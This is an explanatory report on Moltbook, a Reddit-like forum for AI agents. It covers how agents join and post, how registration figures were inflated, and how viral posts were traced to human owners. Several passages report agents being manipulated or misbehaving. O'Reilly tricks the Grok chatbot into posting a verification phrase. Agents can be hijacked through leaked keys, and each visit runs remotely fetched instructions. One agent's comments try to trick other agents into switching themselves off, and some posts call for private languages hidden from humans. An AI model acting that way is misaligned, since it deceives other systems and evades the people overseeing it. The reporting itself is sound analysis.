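# Moltbook's growth figures and the dispute over how autonomous its agents were

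## How Moltbook worked and what was claimed for it in its first week

Moltbook is an internet forum for AI agents, which are programs in which a language model takes actions through software tools instead of only answering in a chat window. It works much like Reddit, with agents posting, commenting and voting in topic communities called "submolts". People may only read. Matt Schlicht, an American technology entrepreneur, opened the site at the end of January 2026. Within a week it was reporting more than 1.5 million registered agents, and people who had never heard of an AI agent were sharing screenshots of its stranger threads. Meta bought it in March 2026.

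The dispute about Moltbook is over whether agents or people decided what the posts said. If agents posted about founding a religion or hiding from human oversight without being asked to, that would be evidence of how such programs behave when left together, but if people typed the posts or told their agents what to write, the posts are evidence about people. Telling these cases apart requires some knowledge of how an agent gets onto the site and what causes it to post.

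*The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026), an analysis of the site's first two weeks, gives Moltbook's launch date as 28 January in one place and 27 January in another. *Autoreflection* (Lewis, 2026), a philosopher's study of an archive of the early posts, probably explains the discrepancy. The archive's only item from the 27th is the site's own welcome post, and posts by outside agents begin on the 28th. The 28th is therefore the date to count from when studying how agents behaved.

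Schlicht's company, Octane AI, sells shopping assistants and other AI agents to online stores. According to Lichtenberg's profile *Meet Matt Schlicht, the man behind AI’s latest Pandora’s box* (2026), an agent named Clawd Clawderberg (a nod to Meta's chief executive) built the site on Schlicht's instructions. Schlicht wrote none of the code himself, and he said the agent deserved something more ambitious than answering emails. NPR's *Moltbook is the newest social media platform* (2026) quotes another version of the idea, a place for bots to spend "SPARE TIME with their own kind." So from the start, the founder described the site as a place where agents did as they pleased.

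### How an agent joins and posts

Most Moltbook agents ran on OpenClaw, free open-source software by the Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger. A person installs it, connects it to a language model such as Anthropic's Claude, and gives it orders through an ordinary messaging app. It can then handle email, files and web pages for that person. The software was called Clawdbot until Anthropic objected that the name was too similar to "Claude". For three days in late January it was called Moltbot, and Moltbook took its name from that version.

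OpenClaw gains abilities through "skills", bundles of plain-text instructions built around a file named SKILL.md. Agents use Moltbook through one of these skills. *Moltbook is the most interesting place on the internet right now* (Willison, 2026), a programmer's blog post of 30 January, describes how this worked that week.

An agent's owner, the person who set it up, copies a line from Moltbook's home page and sends it to the agent. The line contains a link to Moltbook's SKILL.md and an instruction to follow it. The agent downloads this file and a few companion files. SKILL.md has ready-made commands for registering an account, reading posts, writing posts and comments, and opening new submolts. The agent runs the registration command through the site's programming interface (API), which lets software use the site without its web pages. It receives an API key, a secret string that identifies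 the account in later requests. The agent then sends a claim link to the owner, who posts on X to show that the account is theirs.

Registration comes before claiming, so an account can exist without an owner having claimed it. A "registered agent" is any account, claimed or unclaimed. A "human-verified agent" is an account that an owner has claimed. The label does not establish whether a human or the agent writes the posts. Li notes that a person with an API key could post through an agent's account directly.

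Agents return to Moltbook through OpenClaw's heartbeat, a scheduled wake-up. At each heartbeat, according to OpenClaw's documentation, the software sends the model a standard message to read and follow a checklist, HEARTBEAT.md. If nothing on the list needs attention, the model replies with a fixed acknowledgement, which the software discards. Moltbook's SKILL.md includes an instruction to add an entry to this checklist. According to the text Willison copied, if four or more hours have passed since the last Moltbook check, the agent should fetch a further file of instructions from moltbook.com, follow it, and record the time. During such a visit, the agent reads the feed, may write a post or comment, and then goes dormant again.

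Schlicht said in the first days that agents checked the site every 30 minutes or so, whereas Li reports that SKILL.md set a minimum of four hours between checks. Both can be right. OpenClaw's documentation gives 30 minutes as the default gap between heartbeats (an hour for some ways of connecting to Claude), so an agent that visited Moltbook at noon would wake every half hour but not return to the forum until 4:00. This explanation is an inference, and the current version of the documentation is later than the launch, but the explanation fits the text that Willison copied.

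The four-hour interval is also only an instruction that a language model has to read and follow, and nothing in the entry Willison copied would stop an agent that ignored it. Owners can change the interval between heartbeats, confine them to certain hours of the day, or trigger one immediately with a single command. Li adds that agents can reply at once when another account mentions them, without waiting for a heartbeat.

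Willison warned that agents began each visit by fetching instructions from the internet and carrying them out, so whoever controlled moltbook.com could change what every visiting agent did. His concern was security, but the arrangement also bears on autonomy because it gave the site's operator continuing influence over each agent's routine.

### Three ways a post can come about

A reader of Moltbook sees a finished post under an agent's name. That post could have come about in any of three ways. The examples of each here are invented.

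A human-written post is one that a person wrote and published through an agent's account. For example, a developer selling a note-taking app might type "My human finally gave me a memory that lasts", add a link, and send it to the site with the agent's key.

A human-prompted post is one that a model wrote because a person told it to post or told it what to say. For example, an owner might tell their agent to go on Moltbook and argue that agents deserve weekends, and the model would write the post from the owner's idea.

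An autonomous post is one that a model wrote on its own schedule, with no human instruction for that post. For example, an agent's scheduled heartbeat might run at four in the morning, while its owner is asleep. The agent then reads the feed, finds a thread about lost memory files, and posts a description of how it labels its backups.

Astral Codex Ten's *Best Of Moltbook*, an early and widely read post by the blogger Scott Alexander, supposed that owners' instructions ranged from "Post about whatever you want", through naming a topic, to giving the agent text to publish verbatim. The first produces a human-prompted post, because a person asked for it, even though the model chose everything in it. The last produces a human-written post, even though the agent published it. An owner who writes "post something prophetic every day" into HEARTBEAT.md will get autonomous posts on a subject the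 owner chose, since "autonomous" here means only that nobody asked for that particular post.

People also wrote much of what goes into an autonomous post. At the start of each session, an OpenClaw agent loads SOUL.md, an editable file that describes its personality and values. Lewis quotes the opening of the default version as of July: "You're not a chatbot. You're becoming someone." Owners can replace this text, and agents with the right permissions can edit it themselves. But an agent that still uses the default is prompted to wonder what it is before it reads any threads.

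Li lists three topics suggested in SKILL.md, which are describing a job done for "your human" that day, sharing a hard problem, and starting a discussion about what life is like for an AI or an agent. Lewis mentions only the first two and argues that the site did not specifically encourage reflection, which is hard to reconcile with the third. Li's list probably better reflects the file as it was in launch week, because Li's study appeared in February, while Lewis cites a version first opened in April.

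Li found that only 2.46% of the 226,938 posts from the first two weeks closely matched the suggestions. But the phrase "my human" appeared in 17.2% of content before the site's first shutdown at the end of January. Li traces the phrase to the wording of SKILL.md, which may overstate Moltbook's influence, since OpenClaw's own documentation also calls the owner "your human". Either way, the agents got the phrase from files they had loaded.

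The models' training also influences what agents post. Ethan Mollick, who researches AI at the Wharton School, told NPR that language models learn from a great deal of Reddit and science fiction, so "they know how to act like a crazy AI on Reddit". Astral Codex Ten recalled Anthropic's observation that two copies of Claude left to chat freely drift into talk of cosmic bliss. A post about machine consciousness is roughly what one should expect from an agent given a Reddit-like forum, a default file about becoming someone and a suggestion to discuss agent life, whether or not a person is behind the post.

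### The posts that drew attention and the first reactions

Of the themes that made the site famous, consciousness appeared first. Li dates the earliest example, a post about error correction in quantum computing, neuroscience and AI, to 19:25 UTC on 28 January. Lewis highlights a post from about an hour later, the seventh on the site, in which an agent named Dominus described its routine of researching and updating its own memory files and asked whether it was experiencing something "Or just executing instructions?" Consciousness was also the most common of these themes, accounting for 10.2% of content before the shutdown in Li's keyword search.

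Crustafarianism, a religion of crustaceans and moulting in keeping with OpenClaw's lobster theme, appeared on the evening of 29 January. Its founding post announced that the Church of Molt was open and had 63 seats left for prophets. A website for the church followed. One person, going by "rk", said that their agent had started the religion's submolt "while I slept", which was among the most direct claims of autonomy made that week. Astral Codex Ten repeated the claim with the caveat "if they're telling the truth".

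Hostility to humans appeared in the early hours of 30 January, UTC. *Bonus* (2026), a podcast episode about the site from the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy, quotes a typical example: "We are not tools. We are the new gods." According to *Five ways of thinking about Moltbook*, a column from the start of February in the technology newsletter Platformer, the calls for private languages began when one agent complained in a post that "the humans are screenshotting us". Others replied with proposals for a language that only agents could read.

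These last three themes were a small part of the forum. Li found anti-human content in 0.43% of posts made before the shutdown, Crustafarianism in 0.51% and secret languages in 0.75%, which is under 2% in total. When Alexander went through the site in its first days, the most upvoted post, which few people outside the site shared, was an account of a routine coding job done well.

By 30 January Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI and former director of AI at Tesla, had posted that Moltbook was "genuinely the most incredible sci-fi takeoff-adjacent thing I have seen recently", as quoted by Platformer. "Takeoff" is the field's term for a period in which AI improves too fast for people to keep up. The screenshots Karpathy was quoting turned out to be fake. *Top AI leaders are begging people not to use Moltbook* (Roytburg, 2026) reported that by 2 February he was advising people not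 to run such software on their computers.

By 31 January, Elon Musk had called the site "the very early stages of the singularity", the hypothetical point at which machine intelligence surpasses human intelligence and keeps advancing without us. Bill Lee, an executive at the cryptocurrency firm BitGo, said "we're in the singularity". Schlicht said that the agents were creating a civilization.

More careful observers also took the activity to be largely the agents' own. Mollick told NPR that many agents on the site were "genuinely, autonomously connecting with each other", but he doubted that the talk of plots reflected any real intent. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, called Moltbook the first "agent ecology" to combine scale with the messiness of the real world. Petar Radanliev, who works on AI and cybersecurity at Oxford, disagreed in the same week. He told the BBC that it was misleading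 to think of the agents as autonomous and preferred the term "automated coordination", because somebody still has to tell them what to do.

Of the early enthusiasts, Alexander came closest to offering evidence, making two arguments in Astral Codex Ten. The first was that too many comments were arriving too fast for people to have typed them all. This is a good argument against the idea that humans wrote the whole site, but it does not rule out that humans prompted the agents. The second was that when Alexander had a copy of Claude take part, it produced comments much like everyone else's. This shows that a model can write like a Moltbook poster without a person supplying the words, but it does not show what an agent would post unasked, because Alexander had asked this one to participate. Alexander did not claim otherwise, and warned readers that any particularly interesting post might have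 started with a human.

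## The count of registered agents, January to October 2026

Moltbook's home page displays a running count of registered agents, which includes unclaimed accounts and accounts that have never posted. News stories in launch week led with this figure, which made the site look like a society the size of a large city.

The totals below come from people who noted the figure on a particular day. Goldfoot's *Moltbook*, a short digest of other outlets' stories, credits the earliest to The Verge. The AI Times' *Moltbook Crosses One Million Human Visitors* (2026) quotes the next from the site's official account. Roytburg's article for Fortune (2026) and *Behavioral Transfer in AI Agents* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a study that compares agents with their owners, each give a figure for 2 February. The figure for 5 February comes from an Associated Press story, *Moltbook, the Reddit for bots, alarms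 the tech world* (Huamani, 2026). *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* (Chen, Guan and colleagues, 2026) reproduces the home page as it looked in mid-February. The later figures come from the home page itself.

| Date (2026) | Registered agents | Human-verified agents | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 January | over 30,000 | – | The Verge, via Goldfoot |
| 31 January | 150,000 | – | Moltbook's official account, via The AI Times |
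| 2 February | 1.5 to 1.6 million | – | Fortune; Luo and colleagues |
| 5 February | over 1.6 million | – | Huamani |
| Mid-February | over 2.8 million | – | Chen and colleagues |
| 22 March | – | 109,609 | Moltbook home page |
| 7 April | – | 202,743 | Moltbook home page |
| 29 April | 2,888,068 | 204,940 | Moltbook home page |
| 6 June | 2,895,874 | 206,839 | Moltbook home page |

Almost all of the growth came in the first three weeks. The site added more than a million accounts in two days around the start of February, but about 200 a day between 29 April and 6 June. On 3 February, *Moltbook, the viral social media site for AI bots* (Nolan, 2026) quoted an academic who still referred to 770,000 agents.

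### Mass registration

In launch week, Moltbook did not limit how many accounts one sender could register through its API, and the registration process did not check whether a language model was behind each one. A short script could therefore create accounts as fast as the server responded by repeating the registration request with a new name each time.

On 31 January, Gal Nagli, head of threat exposure at the cloud security company Wiz, tried registering accounts in bulk with his OpenClaw agent. In an X post reproduced by NDTV, he called Moltbook's count fake and wrote that the agent "just registered 500,000 users".

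Other reports give a figure of one million. According to Huamani, Nagli said he had directed his agent to register 1 million users. He told Nolan he could register a million in minutes, which describes what was possible, not what he did. The AI Times' *Security Researcher Exposes Critical Moltbook Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes the 500,000 as a single run and puts the total at about a million. The AI Times is a minor outlet, but its version would make both numbers right. The 500,000 is the safer figure because Nagli put it in writing on the day, and it is best read as a minimum.

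The Daily Wire reports that Moltbook's advertised total included these accounts, and the timing supports this. According to the disclosure timeline in *Hacking Moltbook*, Wiz's report on the site's security, Moltbook cut off access to its lists of agents and owners at 23:29 UTC on 31 January. Wiz's count of 1.5 million agents therefore probably dates from that evening, and the official account celebrated 150,000 the same day. If so, Nagli's 500,000 accounts would explain more than a third of the jump from 150,000 to 1.5 million, and a million would explain about three quarters. The total never fell afterwards, so Moltbook does not seem to have removed the test accounts from it.

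The total rose by another 1.2 million between 5 February and the middle of the month, and Nagli's test cannot account for that growth. It remains unclear who created those accounts.

### The ratio of 88 agents to one owner

Wiz could count owners because Moltbook had left its production database open to anyone who found a key in the website's code. The database listed 1.5 million agents but only about 17,000 human owners, or about 88 agents per owner. Wiz concluded that the site was "largely humans operating fleets of bots". Roytburg's article reported that the vast majority of the agents "were not autonomous at all".

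The ratio does not support either conclusion. The figure of 88 agents per owner is a mean, and it would be the same if 16,999 owners had one agent each and a single owner had the other 1,483,001. Removing Nagli's 500,000 test accounts also lowers the ratio to about 59 to 1, and removing a million accounts lowers it to about 29 to 1.

A more serious problem is that most of the accounts probably had no owner on record. The database kept agents and owners in separate tables, and each agent's record contained a claim token, the code a person uses to take ownership of the account. An unclaimed account should therefore have no matching entry among the owners. Chen and colleagues also describe the link to a human as optional. Nagli's accounts were presumably unclaimed, because claiming them would have meant publishing half a million posts on X. So Wiz divided all accounts, including unclaimed ones,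 by the number of people who had claimed one, which does not give the number of accounts per owner.

Somebody did create the unclaimed accounts, of course. But the two totals cannot reveal whether that was five people or five thousand.

Counting only the agents that posted gives a better idea of how many a typical owner ran. When Luo and colleagues collected Moltbook's posts on 2 February, they found 20,894 agents that had posted at least once, of which 17,745 had a linked X account. That is close to the 17,000 owners Wiz had counted. If most owners had run dozens of posting agents, the linked agents should have far outnumbered the owners. The exact ratio can't be calculated, because Luo and colleagues do not report whether any X account was linked to several agents, and some owners' agents had not posted yet. But about one posting agent per owner fits these numbers much better than 88.

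Li found 18,651 distinct X accounts listed as owners but didn't specify which set of agents they came from. There were about 1.2 agents per owner if the accounts came from the initial sample of 22,020 agents, or about 3 if they came from all 55,932 agents seen in the first two weeks.

A high ratio would not show that the agents lacked autonomy either. One person could set up 88 agents and let them run on their heartbeats without telling any of them what to post, while another could dictate every word posted by a single agent. Later in the same report, Wiz more defensibly treated the ratio as a sign of how easily such totals can be inflated when a site has no rate limits or identity checks.

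### Owners' accounts and numbered agents

The 17,000 figure could also be too high as a count of people, because an owner in Moltbook's records is an X account, and one person can have several.

Of the owner accounts that Li examined, 30.9% had no followers, and Li labels these disposable "burner" accounts. A further 6.7% had handles of exactly five letters and eight digits, which Li takes as a mark of automatic creation. Only 5.6% had a thousand followers or more. Luo and colleagues found a similar pattern when they retrieved the X profiles linked to 17,739 agents and looked at up to ten recent original posts from each. In 39% of cases they found nothing except, at most, the standard message used to claim an agent.

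Some of these were surely extra accounts belonging to people who wanted more than one agent. Others may have belonged to people who joined X just to claim their first agent, and whose accounts would also have been empty and without followers. Even if every account in Li's two suspicious groups was a duplicate belonging to one of the remaining 11,639 owners, there would be only two to five agents per person, depending on which sample Li used.

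Li also looked for agents that one operator might have registered in bulk. The method strips trailing numbers and common endings such as "bot", "ai" and "gpt" from each name, then groups agents if three or more share the remaining name. Of the 22,020 agents in the initial sample, 6,823 (31%) fell into 1,448 groups. The largest were "coalition_node" with 167 agents, "xmolt" with 166 and "moltify" with 133.

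A run of 167 agents called "coalition_node" is hard to explain without a common operator. The smaller groups are weaker evidence, since three strangers could easily pick the same popular name and add different endings. Even one of the five largest groups, "Gpt", with 125 agents, has a name that many people might have thought of independently. But the method would miss an operator who gave each agent a random name. The average group had fewer than five members, so Li found a few sizeable fleets and many small clusters that may or may not be fleets.

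### From registered agents to active ones

In June, 206,839 of the 2,895,874 registered agents were human-verified, or 7%. That leaves about 2.7 million accounts that no owner had claimed.

The human-verified count rose by 85% between 22 March and 7 April and then barely moved. New arrivals are unlikely to explain the rise, because few new agents were starting to post by then. Owners may have claimed older accounts after Meta bought the site, or Moltbook may have changed how it counted.

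By 2 February, 20,894 agents had posted, or 1.3% of the 1.6 million registered at the time. Of those that had posted, 3,149 had no linked X account, which suggests that an agent could post in launch week before anyone had claimed it. Mass registration is a better explanation for the silent accounts than the one Luo and colleagues suggest, which is that owners signed up and never configured their agents. Some owners must have done that, but the database held only about 17,000 owners, too few to account for most of the silent agents.

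Three later studies counted every agent that had posted or commented at least once:

- Ayan (2026), in *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform*, found 175,036 by 29 March.
- Lai, Woemmel and colleagues (2026), in *Looking for Something Weird to Happen*, found 181,585 by 15 June.
- De Marzo, Marin and Garcia (2026), in *Collective Behavior of AI Agents*, found 184,909 by 6 October.

These studies collected their data separately and none captured everything, so the small differences between them should not be given much weight. But they all show that very few agents started participating after March. De Marzo and colleagues found that by October only a few tens of agents a day were becoming active for the first time.

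De Marzo and colleagues describe their 184,909 agents as about 12% of registered accounts. They divide a total that runs to October by the 1.5 million accounts Moltbook reported at the beginning of February, before most of the eventual accounts existed. Dividing Lai and colleagues' mid-June count by the home page's total for 6 June gives 6.3%. Human-verified agents outnumbered active ones that month by about 25,000, so at least roughly that many had an owner but had never posted or commented.

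A count of agents that were active at least once also includes those that later stopped. De Marzo and colleagues found that the number of agents posting or commenting each week peaked near 124,000 during the launch period, then fell to less than a tenth of that. Lai and colleagues wanted agents that stayed active, so they required an account at least 15 days old, at least ten regularly spaced posts or comments, and no more than one gap of over a week. Only 30,076 agents met these criteria, about 1% of all those registered.

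### Comments and posts

Moltbook's post and comment totals are inflated, like its registration total, even though a person or program had to produce each post and comment.

In Li's initial sample of 405,707 comments, four accounts wrote 32.4%, and one of them, EnronEnjoyer, wrote 46,074. Of the four accounts' comments with a readable timestamp, 99.8% were from 5 February, after which the accounts almost stopped commenting. When two or more of them commented on the same post, the typical gap between their comments was 12 seconds, and Li infers that one person's script controlled all four. Their comments were more varied than those of other agents, which Li admits counts against a single operator, though a script that fed varied prompts to a language model could produce the same result.

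The 32.4% is a share of the comments Li collected, and Li's crawl probably missed a large part of the site. Li puts the site's total for the first two weeks at 3.86 million comments, whereas Ayan counts 4.4 million on 5 February alone. Ayan also has 371,221 posts from 9 February, more than Li has for the entire fortnight. Both agree that something abnormal happened on 5 February.

Data from later months show the same concentration. De Marzo and colleagues found 33,578 posts where either most comments were duplicates or a handful of accounts wrote most of them. These posts made up 0.8% of all posts but had about half of the comments in the dataset. They were excluded from the analysis.

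Most of the posts were not written for anyone to read. Ayan found that 62.8% of 2.19 million posts up to 29 March were operations involving cryptocurrency tokens. Most used MBC-20, a scheme that outside developers had adapted from one for Bitcoin. An agent "mints" tokens by publishing a short line of code as a post, for example to claim 100 units of a token called CLAW. A separate website scans Moltbook for these lines and credits the tokens to the agent, whose operator can then link a digital wallet and collect them. Moltbook nominally allowed each agent one post every 30 minutes, so anyone who wanted to mint faster had a reason to register more agents.

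Chen and colleagues found a much lower share, classing 18.6% of the posts they had collected by 16 February as spam, mostly minting. But they had only about 293,000 posts, while the home page they reproduce displayed more than 1.5 million. They also found that Moltbook had deleted 57,093 posts between their two rounds of collection, and that 86.8% of these contained words typical of minting. Their collection probably missed most of the minting, and Ayan's figure is better.

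Minting also accounts for much of the apparent growth in active agents. On 9 February, the busiest day for posts, 96% of posts were token operations and 73,750 agents posted for the first time. The weekly peak of 124,000 active agents was therefore probably made up largely of minters. De Marzo and colleagues' spam filter would not have removed them, because it applies only to posts with at least five stored comments, and more than nine in ten token posts had none.

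Of the agents that had posted anything by 29 March, 63.7% had posted only token operations. An agent that mints tokens every half hour without being asked each time is autonomous in the narrow sense, but its posts don't show what agents discuss among themselves. About 62,800 agents had written at least one post in ordinary language by then, roughly 2% of the accounts Moltbook advertised a month later.

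## Who was behind the widely shared posts

A person could easily post on Moltbook as an agent. An agent posts by sending an ordinary web request with its API key, and the server receives the same kind of request whether a model or a person wrote the text. Reece Rogers, a reporter at Wired, used this method to post while posing as an agent and wrote about it on 3 February. Owners could also tell their agents what to post. The Daily Dot's *Is Moltbook, the social network for AI agents, actually real?* describes developers and cryptocurrency influencers sharing screenshots over the first weekend to prove that this worked.

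For the first few days, people could post as somebody else's agent too. Jamieson O'Reilly, a hacker looking for security flaws in the site, found that its open database exposed every agent's API key. 404 Media reported on 31 January that anyone could use the flaw to take control of agents and post whatever they wanted. According to Tech Newsday's *Moltbook backend misconfiguration allowed takeover of AI agents*, 404 Media's reporters confirmed this themselves and, with O'Reilly's permission, demonstrated it. Huamani reports that Nagli, the Wiz researcher, could also rewrite existing posts. Moltbook briefly went offline, fixed the flaw and reset all the keys.

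None of this proves that people wrote the famous posts. The database was presumably open on 29 and 30 January, when many of them appeared, so an intruder could have forged or altered any of them. But O'Reilly gave no example of a famous post forged this way when he spoke to The Verge for *Humans are infiltrating the social network for AI bots* (Field, 2026). He suspected that people had scripted some of the most viral posts, but he had not investigated and thought the human share was "close to impossible to measure". Owners who wanted to write as their own agents did not need the flaw, because they already had the key. The only way to learn who was behind a particular post was to trace it.

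### The posts that people traced

On 31 January, Harlan Stewart looked into the three most viral screenshots of agents discussing private communication. Stewart works in communications at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that warns about the dangers of advanced AI, and so had no obvious interest in playing down a story about scheming machines. Two of the screenshots led to agents whose owners were marketing messaging apps for AI, and the third showed a post that did not exist. Stewart concluded on X that much of the Moltbook material was fake, and Field later reported the finding about the messaging apps.

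The posts could be traced because an owner claims an agent by posting on X, which links the agent to a public account. Anyone can then look at what the owner is selling. This shows who set up the agent and what they stood to gain, but not who wrote the post. The owner might have written it or told the agent to promote the app. An agent that was regularly used to work on a messaging app might also have raised the subject without being told to.

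One reply to Stewart argued that the owner's interest did not make the post fake. It pointed out that one of the agents had disclosed that its owner created the tool it recommended. The tool was also real, and agents could use it to talk privately. The reply is right that the owner's interest doesn't show that a person wrote the post, since an agent can write an advertisement too. But readers were alarmed because they thought agents had come to want privacy from humans, and a post promoting the owner's privacy app is poor evidence of that, even if the agent wrote all of it. The agent was apparently eudaemon_0, whose campaign for encrypted messaging Scott Alexander attributed to "excessive AI loyalty", perhaps with some "direct human puppeteering".

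Moltbook deleted tens of thousands of posts in February, so a post that nobody can find may once have existed. Even so, a screenshot can't support any conclusion about agents without the original post.

Karpathy's praise for the site came with screenshots of a post calling for spaces where humans could not watch, and accounts differ on what was wrong with them. Platformer called the screenshots fake. Business Today (2026) quotes MIT Technology Review as originally reporting that the post was "written by a human pretending to be a bot", which would mean that the post was real but its author was not an agent. Given its subject, the post may be one of those that Stewart linked to an app. If so, someone had a commercial motive for it, but it is again unknown who typed it.

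Some of the best-known items had nothing to do with agents. One was a supposed test to keep humans out by requiring 10,000 clicks in under a second. Know Your Meme (2026) traces it to a joke that an X user posted on 30 January. Platformer says a post in which an agent appeared to publish its owner's credit card details was also fake.

The Grok account is the clearest case of impersonation, because the person responsible described it. Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, replies to people on X. O'Reilly told Field that he had tricked it into posting the phrase Moltbook uses to confirm an agent's owner. Moltbook then verified Grok-1, an account he controlled. Alexander's second post about Moltbook, *Moltbook: After The First Weekend* (2026), describes a tender message about Musk from a verified "Grok", which was probably this account. Alexander had already judged it a fake, since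 Grok lacked the software an agent needs to post there. O'Reilly's admission establishes only that he controlled the account, and a model may well have written the message.

Money was the motive in another case. An agent called Shellraiser declared itself king and received 316,416 upvotes, about fifteen times the number of agents that had posted anything by 2 February. A cryptocurrency token named after it soon had a nominal value of $4.35 million. Nobody admitted to running the campaign, but Alexander was sure that a human had orchestrated it, and the votes are hard to explain otherwise.

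In two further cases, an owner insisted that the agent had acted alone. One was rk, whose agent founded Crustafarianism. The other was Waldemar, whose agent, named after OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman, left comments all over the site that tried to trick other agents into switching themselves off. Waldemar said it had gone rogue. Alexander believed neither man but admitted he had no conclusive evidence. In Waldemar's case, he argued that the campaign took far more intelligence and initiative than any other OpenClaw agent had displayed.

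People investigated these few cases because they seemed suspicious or had spread widely, so the cases fairly represent the screenshots that frightened people on X but not the rest of the forum. None of the checks covered posts about consciousness, which were far more common than posts about secret languages.

### Puppets, parrots or a society

Kai Nicol-Schwarz reported for CNBC on 2 February that posts and comments seemed to result from explicit human direction for each interaction. Will Douglas Heaven made a similar argument in MIT Technology Review on 6 February, calling the site "AI theater". *On Moltbook* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Heaven's argument that even the posts bots wrote were "more puppetry than autonomy", because people set up the accounts and supply the prompts. Cobus Greyling of Kore.ai, a company that builds agent systems for businesses, told Heaven that "nothing happens without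 explicit human direction."

The Grok account and Shellraiser fit this view well. The messaging-app posts fit it in part, since the owners' products probably supplied the subject. But Greyling's claim is too strong, because an agent on its heartbeat can post about a subject that nobody has mentioned to it. Heaven's version avoids this objection by counting standing instructions as strings, but it then applies to every agent with instructions and no longer distinguishes an owner who dictates a manifesto from one who tells the agent to have a good time.

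Much therefore depends on what owners told their agents, but there is little evidence about it. Alexander searched X for people discussing their Moltbook prompts. He found four people or agents willing to talk, and most of the prompts were some variant of "be crazy" or "go viral". Such a prompt could well lead an agent to write about overthrowing humanity, even if nobody told it to pick that subject. He warned that four was a small number and that the most striking posts might come from more specific prompts than people were willing to admit.

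Other commentators accepted that models had written much of the material but doubted that it meant anything. The Economist's *A social network for AI agents is full of introspection—and threats* (2026) suggested a "humdrum explanation" much like Mollick's, that the agents were mimicking social media conversations in their training data. Simon Willison told the New York Times for *A Social Network for A.I. Bots Only. No Humans Allowed* that "most of it is complete slop". He said that when one bot wonders whether it is conscious, others reply by acting out science fiction from their training data.

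Imitation explains why so many agents with different owners wrote about the same thing, which the traced cases don't. The Economist cites an analysis by David Holtz of Columbia University in which 68% of posts from the first three and a half days contained "identity-related" language, a much broader category than Li's consciousness keywords, which matched about a tenth of content. A few people selling messaging apps cannot account for either figure. But the imitation theory is about where the content came from, not who triggered a given post, so Willison and Heaven could both be right about the same post.

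Willison did not think all of the posts were slop. In his first blog post about the site, he said he had found "genuinely useful information", especially in a submolt where agents wrote up things they had learned. One agent described building a way to control an Android phone, which its owner had asked for. Willison took the agents as evidence that such software had become much more powerful within a few months, though he recognised that some people might be telling their agents to post misleading things.

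But practical posts can be invented too. Alexander nearly accepted one in which an agent thanked another for a better way of working. Then he noticed that the first agent claimed it "used to spend weeks" debating software designs. No model could think about a design problem for weeks, and agents of this kind had existed for only a few weeks.

Casey Newton, who writes Platformer, argued that real interaction was taking place despite the fakes. Newton cited the volume of posts and things agents had apparently done, such as swapping instructions, building a website for their church and negotiating the purchase of a car. Newton conceded that in some of these cases a person might have been prompting the agent throughout. The volume of posts is also weaker evidence now, because a simple script can produce it and most of the posts up to the end of March turned out to be token operations.

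In his second post, Alexander proposed a better test, which is whether agents' posts have real causes and real effects, regardless of whether the agents mean what they write. An agent's complaint that it hates working on a cryptocurrency site has a real cause if the project exists and is going badly. It has a real effect if the agent avoids cryptocurrency work when given a choice the next day. A religion that forbids agents from using software tools on the Sabbath is real in this sense if the agents' owners find that nothing gets done that day.

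By this standard, Alexander's verdict after the first weekend was "not too real yet". He did find some effects. One agent had become interested in Islamic thought from reminding its owner to pray, and another agent adopted its distinction between sincerity and showing off. A different agent offered a dollar in cryptocurrency to any agent that would review a product and post about it, and at least one seems to have done so and been paid. Alexander was willing to believe that this happened without human help. Mostly, though, he found a "graveyard of abandoned projects" that agents had announced and never returned to.

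Alexander blamed the models' short time horizon, which is how long a task would take a person if the model can complete it about half the time. For Claude Opus 4.5, then one of the strongest models, it was around four hours. A person could write a manifesto for a new religion in that time but could not build up a church. He therefore suspected that the projects that lasted, including Crustafarianism, had human guidance, unusual software, or a prompt with instructions to keep going. Posts from such a prompt would still be autonomous in the sense used here, though a person chose their subject.

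Holtz's working paper, which Field also reports, supports the view that the agents' interaction was shallow. More than 93% of comments received no reply, and over a third of messages were exact copies of viral templates. Agents evidently read, or at least answered, one another, but they seldom held a conversation.

Karpathy's later judgement combined several of these views. He wrote that much of the activity was "spams, scams, slop" and that a lot of it was "explicitly prompted and fake posts/comments" designed to turn attention into advertising income. Roytburg quotes him calling the whole thing "a dumpster fire". But he still thought a network of so many fairly capable agents, each with its own data and tools, was "simply unprecedented", and he worried about effects nobody could predict. News stories presented this as a retreat under criticism, but he had probably begun to qualify his praise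 within about a day, since Fortune (2026) dates his remarks about unprecedented scale and a "computer security nightmare" to late on Friday 30 January.

### The AI-only test and the sale to Meta

In February, Moltbook introduced a test meant to admit only AI. It reverses the CAPTCHA, a small puzzle that websites commonly use to keep bots out because it is easy for people and hard for software. When an account submits a post, it has to solve a lobster-themed maths problem, written in garbled text, within a short time limit. A language model can decipher the text much faster than a person can.

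At best, a correct answer to the puzzle shows that a language model was involved when the post was submitted, not that the model wrote the post or decided to post it. A person can write the text and have an agent solve the puzzle, or run a script that sends the puzzle to a chatbot and then submits the person's text. *No Agent's Land*, a study of manipulation on Moltbook, adds that people can get past the puzzle manually.

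The test would have made little difference to the cases above. The agents that promoted messaging apps could have passed it regardless of who wrote their posts. O'Reilly's Grok-1 could have passed with the help of any language model, because solving a puzzle does not reveal which model solved it. The test would not have applied to the 10,000-click joke, which was never on the site.

Meta announced on 10 March that it had agreed to buy Moltbook, according to Bloomberg's *Meta to Acquire Moltbook, Viral Social Network for AI Agents* (2026). Some weeks earlier, Meta's chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, had said that he did not find the site particularly interesting, though the humans sneaking in amused him. The Next Web's *Meta has bought Moltbook, the AI agent ‘social network’* (2026) reported that Schlicht and his colleague Ben Parr would join Meta's Superintelligence Labs on 16 March,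 and that neither side had disclosed the price of the deal. Meta's spokesperson praised Moltbook's approach to "connecting agents through an always-on directory" but did not mention the widely shared posts.

Vishal Shah, a Meta executive, wrote in an internal message that Moltbook's team had given agents a way to prove their identity and connect on their owners' behalf. Tech Newsday's *Meta acquires AI agent network Moltbook* quotes the message as describing "a registry where agents are verified and tethered to human owners." The Dallas Express reported that existing customers could keep using the site for the time being.

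A registry like this would help people find out who is responsible for an agent, much as the links to X accounts helped Stewart find the app sellers. It would not show whether the owner had written or requested a particular post. It would also be only as reliable as the check behind it, which accepted O'Reilly's account as Grok in launch week.

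## Attempts to measure autonomy from the timing of posts

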